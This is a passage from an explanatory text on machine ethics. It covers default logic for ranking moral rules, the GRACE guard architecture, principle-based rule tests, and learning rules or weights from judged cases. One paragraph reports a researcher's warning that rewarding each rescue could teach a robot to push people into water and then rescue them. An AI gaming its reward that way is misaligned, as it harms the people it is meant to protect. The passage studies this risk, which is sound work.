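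The problem arises because classical logic is *monotonic*, meaning that adding a fact never removes a conclusion. In moral reasoning, a new fact often should remove one. For example, learning that this is the third refusal in a row should cancel the conclusion that the refusal stays private. *Non-monotonic* logics allow this, and *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) reports that researchers regard one of them, Reiter's default logic, as suitable for representing the conditions that defeat a moral rule. With default rules, the designer can leave both rules as they are and state that the alert rule has priority. The designer can add each new exception as a rule with its own priority, without rewriting the old ones.

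### Deriving a verdict

The philosopher John Horty developed a form of default logic in which the "if" part of a rule states a reason for doing what the "then" part describes. Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, use it to guide a simulated delivery robot. Horty's structure has three parts:

- ***W***, the facts, including which actions rule each other out.
- ***D***, the default rules, each of the form *X* → *Y*.
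- **<**, the ordering. If *δ₁* < *δ₂*, then *δ₂* prevails when the two rules conflict.

The robot has to carry a package across a narrow bridge. One person is standing on the bridge and would fall into the water if the robot pushed past. Another person is already drowning on the far side. The robot has two rules:

- ***δ₁* (wait):** someone is on the bridge → wait.
- ***δ₂* (rescue):** someone is drowning → rescue them.

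*W* contains both facts and the statement that the robot can't wait and rescue at the same time. The designer has ranked rescue above waiting, so *δ₁* < *δ₂*.

Whether a rule runs into a conflict depends on which other rules the robot accepts, so the program can't judge the rules one at a time. It takes a candidate set of rules and checks every rule against it:

1. **Triggered.** The rule's condition follows from the facts and the conclusions of the candidate set.
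2. **Conflicted.** The facts and the conclusions of the candidate set imply the opposite of the rule's conclusion.
3. **Defeated.** Some triggered rule with higher priority has a conclusion that contradicts this rule's conclusion.
4. **Binding.** The rule is triggered, and neither conflicted nor defeated.

A candidate set is acceptable if it contains exactly the rules that come out as binding. Horty calls such a set a *proper scenario*. With two rules there are four candidates:

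| Candidate set | Binding rules if rescue outranks waiting | Binding rules with no ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither rule | Rescue | Wait and rescue |
| Wait | None | **Wait** |
| Rescue | **Rescue** | **Rescue** |
| Both rules | None | None |

The bold entries match their candidate sets. With the ranking, only "rescue" is acceptable, so the robot must go to the drowning person. If the person on the bridge were out of the way, the two duties would be compatible, so both rules would bind and the ranking would have no effect.

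Without the ranking, there are two acceptable sets, and the logic gives no basis for choosing between them. Baum and colleagues have the robot pick one at random. If it picks "wait", it may move left, right or up, stay still, or pull someone out of the water beside it, but it may not move down towards the drowning person. Choosing at random is a poor way to decide whether someone drowns, but it does make the robot fulfil one duty completely, and an observer can see that a ranking is missing.

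The method can also require a lot of computation, because the number of candidate sets doubles with each rule. A program that checked every set for 20 rules would check more than a million. If the facts trigger only a few rules at a time and no rule's conclusion triggers another, the program can ignore the other rules, which keeps the number of sets manageable.

### Ranking every rule in advance

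Horty's ordering can be partial, so a designer may leave some pairs of rules unranked. *Springdrift* (2026), which describes a system for running language-model agents, instead assigns every norm to one of 14 ranked levels, from ethical norms at the top (with a value of 6000) to aesthetic norms at the bottom (500). Each norm is also marked as a requirement, an "ought", or indifferent. A norm on a higher level overrides one on a lower level, and on the same level a requirement overrides an "ought". The system ignores norms that are impossible to follow and lets compatible norms apply together.

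A ladder leaves fewer conflicts open, but the outcome can depend on where the designer puts each norm. In *Springdrift*, legal and professional norms rank above safety. If the designer of the home-care assistant files confidentiality under "professional" and alerting the nurse under "safety", the assistant won't tell the nurse about a dangerous refusal. If the designer files the alert under "ethical" instead, it will. A ladder also doesn't resolve conflicts between requirements on the same level.

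Priorities can change in either system. Horty also describes *variable* priorities, which depend on further reasons. For example, the assistant could normally rank a patient's privacy above a minor risk but reverse the order if the patient lives alone. Variable priorities make the rule base more accurate but harder to read, because the reader has to work out the ranking for each case.

### The three modules of GRACE

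GRACE, the architecture from January 2026 whose name stands for "Governor for Reason-Aligned ContainmEnt", puts Horty's logic inside a larger agent. Jahn and colleagues divide each decision among three modules:

1. **The Moral Module** extracts morally relevant facts from the observation, applies the rules, and produces a list of permitted types of action, such as "protect this information".
2. **The Decision-Making Module** contains the original agent, which may be a language model. It receives the list and proposes a specific action that serves its task, such as dialling a number.
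3. **The Guard** checks whether the proposed action belongs to a permitted type. If not, it blocks the action and may request another proposal.

If *o* is the observation and Φ is the list of permitted types, the sequence is:

- Φ = Moral(*o*)
- proposal = Decide(Φ, *o*)
- action = Guard(proposal, Φ, *o*)

Only the Moral Module has to use explicit logic. The Decision-Making Module can be any kind of agent, and the Guard can use a neural network to interpret what it observes. The Moral Module may also pass on the reasons behind its list. Jahn and colleagues warn that without these reasons, the agent could end up in a "Kafkaesque" position, in which the Guard keeps blocking its actions and it can't learn why.

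A Moral Advisor outside the agent reviews its actions. The advisor could be a single person, an expert committee or a set of publicly agreed principles, and it has final authority over the rules.

The rules contain variables, so a designer can write "if *X* is private information, protect *X*" once instead of a separate rule for every address and diagnosis. The Moral Module fills in the variables for the current case. However, GRACE does not rank two uses of the same rule. Suppose a patient asked the agent last week never to discuss her brother, and today asks it for help with a letter to him. "Follow the patient's wishes" now applies twice with opposite results, and a priority between different rules cannot resolve the conflict.

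### A missing rule

Jahn and colleagues illustrate GRACE with an imaginary AI therapist, and say that the example is no endorsement of using AI in this way. The therapist starts with two rules:

- **Privacy:** if information is private, protect it.
- **Wishes:** if the patient expresses an explicit wish, follow it.

Wishes outrank privacy, so a patient can ask the therapist to share her records with her doctor.

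A depressed patient then writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. The privacy rule applies because his location is private, but the wishes rule doesn't because he hasn't asked for anything. The Moral Module's list therefore contains only the instruction to protect his location. An emergency call would reveal where he is, so the Decision-Making Module may choose to do nothing. The Guard would approve that choice after confirming that it doesn't reveal his location.

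Each module has worked as designed, but the therapist has ignored a man who is about to hurt himself. Even a network that estimated the risk of self-harm perfectly would not have prevented this, because no rule covered that risk.

The advisor sees what happened and sends feedback with three parts: what the agent did (nothing), what it should have done (report the risk), and why (the harm was foreseeable). The Moral Module first checks whether "report the risk" was on its list. If it had been, the fault would lie with the other two modules. It was not, so the Moral Module adds a third rule:

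- **Reporting:** if harm is foreseeable, report the risk.

It also ranks the new rule above every rule that applied in the criticised case, here the privacy rule. The same patient message would now lead to an emergency call. The method is quick and easy to follow, and the advisor needs no knowledge of logic. But the correction comes after the failure, so a hospital would want advisors to find such gaps in simulated conversations first.

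An agent that lacks a rule may do nothing, or it may carry on with its task. The therapist did nothing because the privacy rule blocked the useful response, while a delivery robot with no rule about people who are drowning continues its delivery. GRACE's description doesn't specify what should happen when no rule applies. Taken literally, the Guard passes an action only if it fits a permitted type, so an empty list would block every action. In the earlier design by Baum and colleagues, an empty set of duties leaves every action available. A designer has to choose one of these defaults, and both are risky for a therapist.

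### An unranked conflict

In the next case, the patient sends the same message but adds a request not to intervene. All three rules now apply:

| Rule | What it favours | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Privacy | Protecting his location | Defeated by reporting |
| Wishes | Not intervening | Permitted |
| Reporting | Reporting the risk | Permitted |

Earlier feedback ranked reporting above privacy, but nobody has ranked reporting against the patient's wishes. The Moral Module therefore lists both "report the risk" and "do not intervene", and the Decision-Making Module chooses between them. Its choice may depend on how likely the patient is to act, whether an intervention would succeed, and which option better serves the therapy. Jahn and colleagues present this as a good use of the network's flexibility.

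GRACE leaves the most important moral decision in the example to the network, which is probably better than chance at judging how serious the threat is but can't give reliable reasons for its choice. The Guard will accept either choice, and the record will show only that both were permitted. A safer design would contact a person immediately when a conflict is unranked, at least where someone could die.

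Under Horty's definitions, once the facts trigger the reporting rule, it defeats the privacy rule, even if the agent then decides not to report. The agent could leave the patient alone and still protect his location, but the written rules no longer require it to. They would also let a therapist that respects his wish tell an acquaintance where he is, provided the acquaintance wouldn't intervene. The designer would need to restore the privacy rule whenever the agent chooses not to report.

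Finally, suppose the Decision-Making Module chooses to report the risk and proposes calling a particular number. The Guard checks that the call counts as reporting the risk, and may reject it if the number doesn't belong to an emergency service. This check is simple if the Guard has a list of emergency numbers. Checking a written message would be much harder, as with other governors.

### What researchers have built

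The AI therapist has not been built. Jahn and colleagues mention two proof-of-concept programs, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models, and are developing a full open-source version. They have not yet tested how much the moral rules slow the agent down or reduce its performance, how reliably it follows them in new situations, or whether it can learn from real human advisors. They also still need a logical language for describing types of action and a way to generate the Guard's checks from it.

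Lisa Dargasz describes the reinforcement-learning program in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. It controls the delivery robot in a small grid world. One network learned to deliver packages, a second learned to rescue people, and a third learned to predict which moves would push someone off the bridge. A program playing the advisor taught the robot both rules and ranked rescue above waiting. Dargasz compared it with an agent that had no rules and learned from a reward combining deliveries, rescues and pushes. Each completed 1,000 test runs:

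| Result | Agent with rules | Agent with moral rewards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Packages delivered | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Runs with someone in the water | 631 | 874 |
| Rescues | 631 | 874 |
| People pushed off the bridge | 44 | 0 |

The agent with rules pushed people only in the 44 runs where its duties conflicted, as its ranking allowed. The other agent did better because it learned that it could wait one step for the bridge to clear and still arrive in time. It also learned where a person would fall in, and waited there. Under the ranking, the conflict became a choice between two people, although a short delay could solve it.

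Dargasz then made the outcomes random and started every run with both people at risk. Pushing past someone on the bridge now knocked them into the water half the time. When the chance of drowning at each step was 10%, the agent with rules made 761 rescues and pushed 456 people in 1,000 runs. At 30%, it made 413 rescues and pushed 450 people, and its ranking stayed the same. Dargasz argues that this stability can be an advantage, because an agent shouldn't reverse its moral priorities when a risk rises from 10% to 11%. That is reasonable for small changes, but a ranking that can't change when the risk triples needs an added condition.

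The separate parts made repairs easier. When Dargasz moved the place where people fell in, both types of agent often went to the wrong spot. The type with rules needed only a new rescue network, while the other type needed a new reward calculation and complete retraining.

As in the Pac-Man tests, the simulation supplied the morally relevant facts directly, and the networks only worked out how to carry out the rules' instructions. The advisor was a program with fixed rules, so its advice was consistent, whereas human advisors sometimes contradict themselves or change their minds.

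### Testing a rule against moral principles

GRACE adopts whatever rule its advisor supplies, so a bad advisor produces a bad rule base. In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) propose a way to check whether a rule is morally acceptable. They treat each rule as an *action plan*, which states an action and the agent's reasons for it. From three general principles, they derive *test propositions*, statements that must be true if the plan is ethical. Logic determines the content of each test proposition, and data help determine whether it is true.

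Their *generalisation principle* comes from Kant. It requires that an agent's reasons would still hold if everyone with the same reasons acted the same way. If *C* stands for the reasons and *A* for the action, the test for agent *a* is:

◇ₐ *P*( ∀*x*(*C*(*x*) ⇒ₓ *A*(*x*)) ∧ *C*(*a*) ∧ *A*(*a*) )

Here ⇒ₓ means that agent *x* takes the reasons to justify the action, *P* means "it is physically possible that", and ◇ₐ means "*a* can rationally believe that". In words, *a* can rationally believe that it is physically possible for everyone to follow the plan while *a*'s reasons still hold and *a* acts on them.

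One of their examples is an ambulance whose software follows the plan "if the siren and lights would get us there sooner, use them":

1. **State the plan.** *C* is "the siren and lights would save time", and *A* is "use them".
2. **Generalise it.** Every ambulance uses its siren on every trip, including trips that are not emergencies.
3. **Consult the data.** Researchers find out how drivers would react. Suppose most would start to ignore sirens.
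4. **Draw the conclusion.** The siren would no longer save time, so *C* would be false. The plan can't be universal and still have its reason, so it is unethical.

A narrower plan, "use the siren if it would save time and someone's life is in danger", would probably pass, because drivers would still have good reason to move aside. But a designer could cheat by adding conditions to a bad plan until it applies so rarely that nothing changes when everyone follows it. Kim and colleagues require the plan to state the most general conditions that the agent takes as its justification. However, a machine's "reasons" are whatever the designer typed, unlike a person's actual reasons, which someone could ask about.

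The *autonomy principle* forbids an agent to interfere with another person's ethical action plan without informed consent. Suppose a woman plans to cross the road if no cars are coming. She hasn't noticed a car, and a bystander pulls her back. He has used force but has not violated her autonomy, because her plan applied only if the road was clear. The home-care assistant could use similar reasoning about a patient who refuses a tablet because she wrongly believes she has already taken it.

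Under the *utility principle*, an agent must choose an action that it can rationally believe will produce at least as much total benefit as any available alternative. The comparison includes only actions that satisfy the first two principles, so a large benefit can't justify violating someone's autonomy.

The autonomy test can give strange results when the outcome is uncertain. Kim and colleagues consider a driver who can brake to avoid a pedestrian but may cause the car behind to crash into his car. Not braking fails the test because it is certain to injure the pedestrian seriously. Braking passes because the car behind might stop in time, "even if this is improbable". Braking is sensible here, but the test would give the same answer if the crash behind were 95% likely and involved a full bus, because it separates only possible outcomes from impossible ones and so can't set a threshold for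 acceptable risk.

### Why observed values are not enough

Kim and colleagues designed the method so that machine learning would supply facts and never principles, because of the philosophical gap between "is" and "ought". Data about human judgments show what people do or approve of. Without a moral premise, those facts don't logically imply that anyone ought to do the same.

Kim and colleagues accept that the premise "machines ought to share our values, whatever they are" would complete the argument, but the premise would itself need a justification, which more data about our values can't provide. They give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that accurately learned the conduct of its Twitter users and began to repeat their racist and misogynistic messages.

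The difficulty remains when designers select better people to learn from. Kim and colleagues cite research finding that even professional ethicists' judgments are vulnerable to bias and irrelevant factors. A designer already needs some moral standard to decide whose judgments are unbiased, so deriving that standard from the selected judgments would be circular.

The argument refutes the claim that a classifier's accuracy proves its verdicts right, but it doesn't show that the verdicts are wrong or that a network can't usefully copy good judgment. It also doesn't establish the three principles, which Kim and colleagues explain only briefly and don't try to defend in full. A critic can question why machines ought to follow Kant as easily as why they ought to follow the public. Jahn and colleagues avoid claiming a single ethical truth and settle for decisions whose reasons people can inspect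 and challenge.

Public opinion can still be a relevant fact. In some places, drivers expect others to pull into moving traffic without waiting for a gap, and make room for them. Elsewhere the same manoeuvre causes accidents. A self-driving car should therefore learn the local custom because it affects who gets hurt, though the duty to avoid hurting people comes from the principle.

### Comparing the two methods

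| Question | GRACE | Kim and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What must the network supply? | Facts about the current case | Evidence about what people value and how they would behave |
| Who writes the rules? | A designer writes the first ones, and an advisor's feedback adds more | A designer writes action plans, and the principles reject bad ones |
| What if no rule applies? | The agent may idle or carry on until the advisor objects | There is no plan to test until someone proposes one |
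| What if rules conflict? | Priorities decide, and the agent chooses if there are none | Plans that fail a test drop out, and utility decides among the rest |

The evidence that Kim and colleagues need may be harder to get than it appears. A hospital can collect examples of foreseeable self-harm, but nobody has records of what happens when every ambulance always uses its siren. Researchers would have to ask drivers what they would do, and people often predict their own behaviour badly. An agent that follows an approved plan must also recognise when the plan's conditions hold, so the method supplements a classifier rather than replacing it. Kim and colleagues leave the engineering aside and report no working system.

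Their method can also help reveal a missing rule, because a designer can test inaction. The action plan "If a patient threatens to hurt himself, do nothing" would probably fail the utility test, since reporting the threat would do more good. The designer could discover the gap before the therapist met a patient, although somebody would still have to think of the situation.

The two methods could work together, with the tests checking each rule before it enters GRACE's rule base. For example, the therapist's original ranking of wishes above privacy is sensible when a patient wants to share her own records, but neither rule specifies whose information is involved. If a man asks for another patient's address, the ranking favours giving it to him. The autonomy test would reject this plan if the other patient is hiding from him, because giving him her address would be inconsistent with her plan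 to keep it secret. The designer could then limit the wishes rule to the patient's own information.

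## Learning rules and priorities from judged cases

Someone had to state the ambulance plan and the therapist's reporting rule before anyone could test or apply them. People often find it easier to judge a case than to state the principle behind their judgment. A nurse may be sure that one refusal should be reported to a doctor and another should not, yet be unable to explain the difference. Some programs therefore derive explicit rules from a set of judged cases.

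A neural network can learn from the same verdicts, as Guarini's did, but it produces a set of parameters, while a rule-learning program produces a statement that people can read, dispute and edit. The program needs more preparation because it can't start from a conversation. A person or a network must first describe each case in the terms that the rule will use.

### From verdicts to a principle

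The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson built an early example, MedEthEx, for one medical dilemma. When a competent adult patient refuses a treatment that a health-care worker recommends, the worker must decide whether to accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

The Andersons started from *prima facie duties*, which, like default rules, hold unless a stronger duty overrides them. The three duties they used were to respect the patient's autonomy, avoid harm and promote the patient's welfare. Each action gets a score on each duty, from −2 for a severe violation to +2 for full satisfaction. The program compares two actions by subtracting one action's scores from the other's.

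It then uses *inductive logic programming*, a method that learns logical rules from examples. Each judged case supplies a true example, such as "trying again is better than accepting the refusal", and a false one, which is the reverse. The program begins with the claim that every action is better than every other, which covers all the correct and wrong verdicts. It then narrows the claim by requiring minimum differences in the scores, until the claim covers every correct verdict and no wrong one.

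The dilemma had only 18 possible cases. The Andersons trained the program on four of them, and the resulting principle gave the right answer in the other 14. Under this principle, the worker should challenge a refusal that isn't fully autonomous if accepting it would violate the duty to avoid harm to any degree, or severely violate the duty to promote welfare. The Andersons believe nobody had stated this principle explicitly before.

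Getting 14 new cases right from four examples is impressive, but all 18 cases involved the same duties and the same two actions. The Andersons also took the correct answers from a published discussion of similar cases and assumed that bioethicists agreed with those answers. The principle did transfer to one related problem, since Ethel, the eldercare system described earlier, uses it to decide when to notify an overseer instead of when to try again.

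### Three cases, then a fourth

Suppose the home-care assistant can either alert the nurse or keep a refusal private, and only two duties matter. Each cell below gives the score for alerting, then the score for keeping the refusal private. *H* and *P* are the differences between those two scores.

| Case | Preventing harm | Respecting privacy | *H* | *P* | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
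| 1. A vitamin tablet | 0, 0 | −1, +1 | 0 | −2 | Keep private |
| 2. One antibiotic tablet | +1, −1 | −1, +1 | 2 | −2 | Keep private |
| 3. Heart medicine, third day | +2, −2 | −1, +1 | 4 | −2 | Alert |

The program starts with "alerting is always better", which is wrong in cases 1 and 2. A limit on *P* can't help, because *P* is the same in all three cases. A limit on *H* can, and the program arrives at this rule:

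- Alert if *H* ≥ 3.

A limit of 4 would fit just as well, so the three cases don't settle what to do when *H* is 3.

In a fourth case, a patient refuses the same antibiotic but is too confused to understand what she is refusing. Keeping quiet now does less to respect her wishes, so it scores 0 on privacy instead of +1. That gives *H* = 2 and *P* = −1, and the nurses' verdict is to alert. The rule gets this wrong. Lowering its limit to 2 would correct case 4 but spoil case 2, so the program has to add a second condition:

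- Alert if *H* ≥ 3, or if *H* ≥ 2 and *P* ≥ −1.

The assistant should therefore always report a large harm, but report a moderate one only if the loss of privacy is small. The new condition does not change the first three verdicts.

If case 4 had the same scores as case 2, the two cases would have identical descriptions but opposite verdicts, and no principle could fit both. People would then have to use a finer scale, add a duty that separates the cases, or admit that one verdict was a mistake. The Andersons' method allows finer scales and new duties. Their later program, GenEth, extends the approach to other kinds of dilemma through a dialogue with ethicists, who supply the cases and their morally relevant features.

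The scores already contain moral judgments. A nurse who thinks a missed antibiotic is as bad as a missed heart tablet will disagree with case 2 before any learning begins.

### A judge who names the neglected reason

The Andersons' experts compare two actions in advance. The delivery robot in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* learns from criticism of what it has just done. It starts with no moral rules at all. At each move, it goes through these steps:

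1. **Facts.** The simulation reports whether someone is on the bridge and whether someone is in the water.
2. **Duties.** The robot applies the rules it has learned so far, using Horty's logic, and settles on a compatible set of duties.
3. **Action.** If one of the duties is a goal, such as rescuing someone, a network trained for that goal takes control. If the duties are only constraints, such as not pushing anyone, the delivery network ranks the moves. A filter passes on the highest-ranked move that another network considers safe.
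4. **Judgment.** A judge compares the move with what the robot ought to have done. If the robot neglected a duty, the judge names the duty and the fact that gave rise to it.
5. **Update.** As in GRACE, the robot adds the rule if it is missing and ranks it above every rule that it followed when it made the mistake. It also fills in what follows from the new ranking. If A outranks B and B outranks C, then A outranks C.

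Suppose the robot pushes past someone on the bridge. The judge says that it should have avoided pushing past because someone was there, and the robot adds its first rule. Later, one person blocks the bridge while another is drowning. The robot has only the bridge rule, so it waits. The judge says that it should have gone to the rescue because someone was drowning. The robot adds the rescue rule and ranks it above the bridge rule in a single step.

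Two lessons were enough here. Baum and colleagues proposed the update in 2024, and they point out that people already criticise one another this way.

However, the update can change more priorities than the judge intended. Dargasz gives the example of a robot with one rule for rescuing any living being, one for people and one for animals. A person and an animal are drowning in different places, and the judge wants the person saved first even though the animal is closer. The update then ranks the rule about people above both the rule about animals and the general rule. Dargasz welcomes this result, but the same mechanism can rank a new rule above one that had nothing to do with the mistake. If the home-care assistant was also following a rule against making noise at night when it failed to alert the nurse, the update will rank alerting the nurse above keeping quiet from then on.

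### What the tests add

After 100 runs with feedback, the robot had learned the same rules and ranking as the program that judged it. This shows that the update can recover a known set of rules from criticism, but it doesn't show how the robot would perform with people, whose rules nobody knows in advance.

Most of the tests used a 7-by-7 grid. On a 9-by-9 map with three bridges and four moving people, the robot delivered its package in all 1,000 runs. Someone ended up in the water in 577 runs, and the robot made 568 rescues. It pushed people off a bridge 40 times, matching the 40 conflicts it detected. The rival agent with moral rewards needed a program to calculate how heavily to weight those rewards, and on this map the calculation exceeded its two-hour limit.

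Learning a rule doesn't teach the robot how to make deliveries while following it. In one test, a person permanently blocked one of two bridges. The delivery network, trained without the filter, had learned to favor that bridge, so the robot kept trying to cross it and made no deliveries in 1,000 runs. After the network was trained with the filter on, the robot delivered every package by the other bridge without pushing anyone.

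Dargasz then moved the person to the other bridge:

| Networks retrained | Deliveries in 1,000 runs | Pushes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,000 | 438 |
| The one that predicts pushes | 586 | 0 |
| That one and the delivery network | 1,000 | 0 |

In the first row, the robot's rules were still correct and it detected no conflict between them, but the training data for the network that predicted pushes had never included a person in that position. A new prohibition can cause a similar problem, because the delivery network may have to learn a new route that complies with it. By contrast, a new duty to rescue people needs only a new rescue network.

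A network's training may also not match the judge's view of what a duty requires. The judge expected the robot to stay off an occupied bridge, but training had penalised it only for pushing someone. The robot therefore walked up close to people, and the judge criticised it even though it had the right rule. The rescue network posed a more serious risk. Dargasz warns that rewarding each rescue would probably have taught the robot to push people into the water and then rescue them, so she rewarded it only when nobody was left in the water.

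A fundamental limit she states is that she had to know in advance which duties the robot would learn, because she trained the rescue network and the network that predicts pushes before the robot learned the corresponding rules. To learn a duty she had not anticipated, the robot would need to create and train a network for it while in use. She also notes that the tests covered only two duties, and that the fixed ranking ignores how likely each action is to succeed.

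### When two lessons contradict each other

Baum and colleagues leave the handling of inconsistent feedback to future research. Their published procedure only adds rules and rankings, so the definitions in the previous section determine how it responds to contradictory feedback.

Suppose one judge has taught the robot to rank rescue above waiting. Later, the robot pushes past someone to reach a drowning person, and a second judge objects that it should have waited. The robot adds the opposite ranking and keeps the first. Each rule now outranks the other, so each defeats the other whenever they conflict, and the only acceptable set of rules is the empty one. The robot then continues delivering its package, because it has no duties left in the situation both judges cared about.

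More criticism can't repair this, because the update ranks the named rule above the rules the robot followed, and in this situation the robot followed none. Someone has to delete a ranking by hand instead.

Storing each ranking with the case that produced it would be safer than removing the old ranking whenever a new lesson reverses it. Removal is simpler, but the most recent judge would then always win, which is hardly better than chance if the judges simply disagree. If the cases are stored, the system could show a person both cases when a new ranking reverses an old one. The person may notice a difference between them, such as how long the drowning person had been in the water, and turn it into a new condition.

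### Weights instead of rankings

In the antibiotic and heart medicine cases, no fixed ranking of the two duties gives the right verdict in both. The assistant wrongly reports the antibiotic if preventing harm always comes first, and wrongly stays silent about the heart medicine if privacy does. A rule base can avoid this by adding "serious harm" to a rule's condition, but then a classifier has to decide which harms are serious.

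Benoît Alcaraz, Aleks Knoks and David Streit proposed another solution in 2024, which is to estimate a numerical weight for each reason. Their method starts from cases in which people have classified an action as required, forbidden or permissible. A program searches for weights with which weighing the reasons for and against each action gives the same verdict people gave. The method then uses these weights to judge new cases.

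A simplified version works on the home-care example. Give preventing harm a weight of 1 and respecting privacy a weight of *w*, and alert the nurse if *H* + *wP* is above zero. The cases then limit *w*:

- **Case 1:** −2*w* must be below zero, so *w* > 0.
- **Case 2:** 2 − 2*w* must be below zero, so *w* > 1.
- **Case 3:** 4 − 2*w* must be above zero, so *w* < 2.

Any weight *w* between 1 and 2 fits the first three verdicts. The total in case 4 is 2 − *w*, which is positive for all of those weights, so the first three verdicts are enough to predict the fourth. That fourth verdict forced the Andersons' kind of rule to change. Weights did better here because they rely on reasons adding up in a regular way, as they do in this example.

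That assumption is also the main risk. As in a payoff model, several trivial reasons can together outweigh a patient's privacy. Dancy thinks a reason can count for an action in one case and against it in another, which a single fixed weight can't represent.

The estimate may also be less precise than it looks. For a new case with *H* = 3 and *P* = −2, a weight of 1.2 produces an alert and a weight of 1.8 does not, though both weights fit all four verdicts. If the program reports only one of them, its users can't tell that the nurses' verdicts don't settle the new case. Exact weights are also hard to discuss. A daughter can argue about whether her mother's safety should come before her privacy, but she has little to say about whether the weight on privacy should be 1.4 or 1.5.

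Dargasz suggests a compromise that keeps the ranking but makes it depend on likely outcomes. Avoiding a push comes first if the robot can still expect to make the rescue, and otherwise the rescue comes first. This would probably solve the problem of the robot that pushed people when it could have waited one step. It still needs a threshold for how likely the rescue must be, but a reader can at least see which decision the threshold affects. Dargasz argues that the judge's feedback should set it, because the choice is a moral one.

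### Comparing the three methods

| Question | Principle from scored duties | Rules and ranking from criticism | Estimated weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How many cases? | Four were enough for MedEthEx's narrow dilemma | At least one for each missing rule, and more for conflicts that remain unranked | Enough to narrow each weight, which depends on the number of reasons |
| What if verdicts contradict each other? | No principle fits until people change the scores, the duties or a verdict | Both rules lapse when they conflict | The search can accept weights that break some verdicts |
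| Can a later lesson undo an earlier one? | The principle may change, but it must still fit every earlier verdict | No, the procedure never removes a ranking | Yes, because every weight can shift |

Criticism needs the fewest cases when there are few rules. With 20 rules there are 190 pairs to rank, though many never conflict and some rankings follow from others. The robot also has to make a mistake before it learns anything, whereas with the other two methods, experts can judge imaginary cases before anyone uses the device.

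For a home-care assistant, the Andersons' way of handling contradictions seems the best of the three because it stops and shows people which cases they have judged inconsistently. Estimated weights are less affected by occasional careless verdicts, but a designer who uses them should rerun every old case after each update and report any verdict that has changed.

### Starting from principles instead

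Judging cases takes experts' time, so some researchers use language models to derive rules from general principles. *Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation* (Rehan, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a person states a goal in ordinary language. A language model lists conditions for achieving it, merges duplicates and translates the conditions into logic. It also judges which conditions are necessary and which combinations are sufficient. A second stage is meant to check the rules for contradictions and safety before they enter the rule base.

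Rehan and colleagues tried the first stage on two driving goals with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. The model worked from German traffic law, basic physics and further principles that ChatGPT had generated. It reduced the conditions for merging into heavy traffic from eight to four, and those for holding a constant speed on a motorway from eight to six. The researchers conclude that the system can derive minimal sets of necessary and sufficient rules.

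Their own examples give reason for doubt. For the merging goal, the model first classified only two of the four conditions as necessary. When it removed conditions one at a time, it found that removing any one of the four made merging impossible. Rehan and colleagues take this as evidence that some conditions matter only in combination, but each of the four appears as a necessary set by itself, so the two results seem to contradict each other.

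The translation into logic is also weak. Under one rule, a car has a safe distance in front and behind if traffic isn't dense. But a driver can follow too closely on a nearly empty road, and the rule can't apply to heavy traffic, the situation it was written for.

A newer model might avoid these mistakes, but the second stage would still have to catch any that remained. Rehan and colleagues report no results for that stage and leave automatically detecting conflicts with existing rules to future work. Judged cases could fill part of this gap. For example, one of the two supposedly sufficient sets of conditions for the motorway goal doesn't require the road to be free of obstacles. A single judged case, in which a driver holds a steady speed towards a stopped lorry, would be enough to reject that set.

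## Settling disagreements between the network and the rules

Before deployment, designers can find bad rules by checking them against cases that people have already judged. Once the agent is running, the network and the rules may disagree about a case that nobody has judged, so designers need to decide beforehand how the agent will choose between them.

Suppose the home-care assistant has a second network, trained on nurses' past decisions, that gives a verdict on each refusal as a whole. A patient refuses an antibiotic tablet and says that the last one made her fall. No rule mentions side effects, and the estimated risk from missing the dose is low, so the rules require the assistant to keep the refusal private. The second network recommends an alert, with a probability of 0.8 that a nurse would agree. The designer could settle the disagreement in four ways:

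| Procedure | Result in this case | What it depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The rules always prevail | Keep the refusal private | Whether someone has written a rule for side effects |
| The more confident part prevails | Alert, unless the rules' confidence is above 0.8 | Confidence levels that mean the same thing for both parts |
| The agent weighs the verdicts jointly | Either, depending on the weights | Who chose the weights, and how |
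| A person decides | Whatever the reviewer thinks best | Whether a reviewer can answer in time |

### When one part simply wins

The procedure that is easiest to understand gives the rules precedence, as a governor does. The network's verdict then counts only where no rule applies, as when a confused patient refuses a harmless tablet. This is predictable, but it preserves every mistake in the rules. If the network recommends an alert each time a patient mentions a fall, the assistant will ignore it every time. The designer should at least log overruled verdicts, because fifty similar entries would show which rule is missing.

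Confidence levels are hard to compare because a rule doesn't come with one, so the designer has to assign one. If the designer sets it to 1, the agent always follows the rule. The designer could instead test the rule against past cases. If nurses agreed with it in 85% of them, its confidence would be 0.85 and the refusal would stay private. But 85% is an average, and nurses may agree with the rule much less often when a tablet has caused a fall. The network's probability is specific to the case, but it can be very high for strange inputs, on which the network is least reliable.

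This procedure also ignores every recommendation except the strongest. Suppose three independent sources, each right 70% of the time, recommend an alert, and one that is right 75% of the time recommends silence. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of an alert are (0.7/0.3)³ ÷ (0.75/0.25), or about 4.2 to 1, but the procedure would still choose silence.

### How DelphiHYBRID weighs many judgements

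DelphiHYBRID adds explicit rules to Delphi, the network trained on crowdworkers' moral judgements. It gathers many judgements about one event and looks for the most consistent set. One of the examples from Jiang and colleagues is "shooting a bear to save your child", which the system handles in four steps:

1. **Split the event.** A parser divides the sentence into a main event ("shooting a bear") and a secondary one ("save your child"). GPT-3 writes paraphrases, such as "defending your child by shooting a bear". Filters discard paraphrases that differ too much in length, change who does what, or don't mean the same as the original.
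2. **Collect judgements.** Delphi classifies the event, its parts and its paraphrases as positive, neutral or negative. A set of written rules does the same.
3. **Link the judgements.** The program compares them in pairs. Under an *identity* constraint, two judgements about the same moral concept should match. Under *entailment*, a judgement about one concept implies a judgement about another. Under *contradiction*, two judgements are fundamentally in tension. The program records a link wherever a pair breaks its constraint.
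4. **Choose a verdict.** A solver decides which judgements to keep, and the majority of those becomes the verdict.

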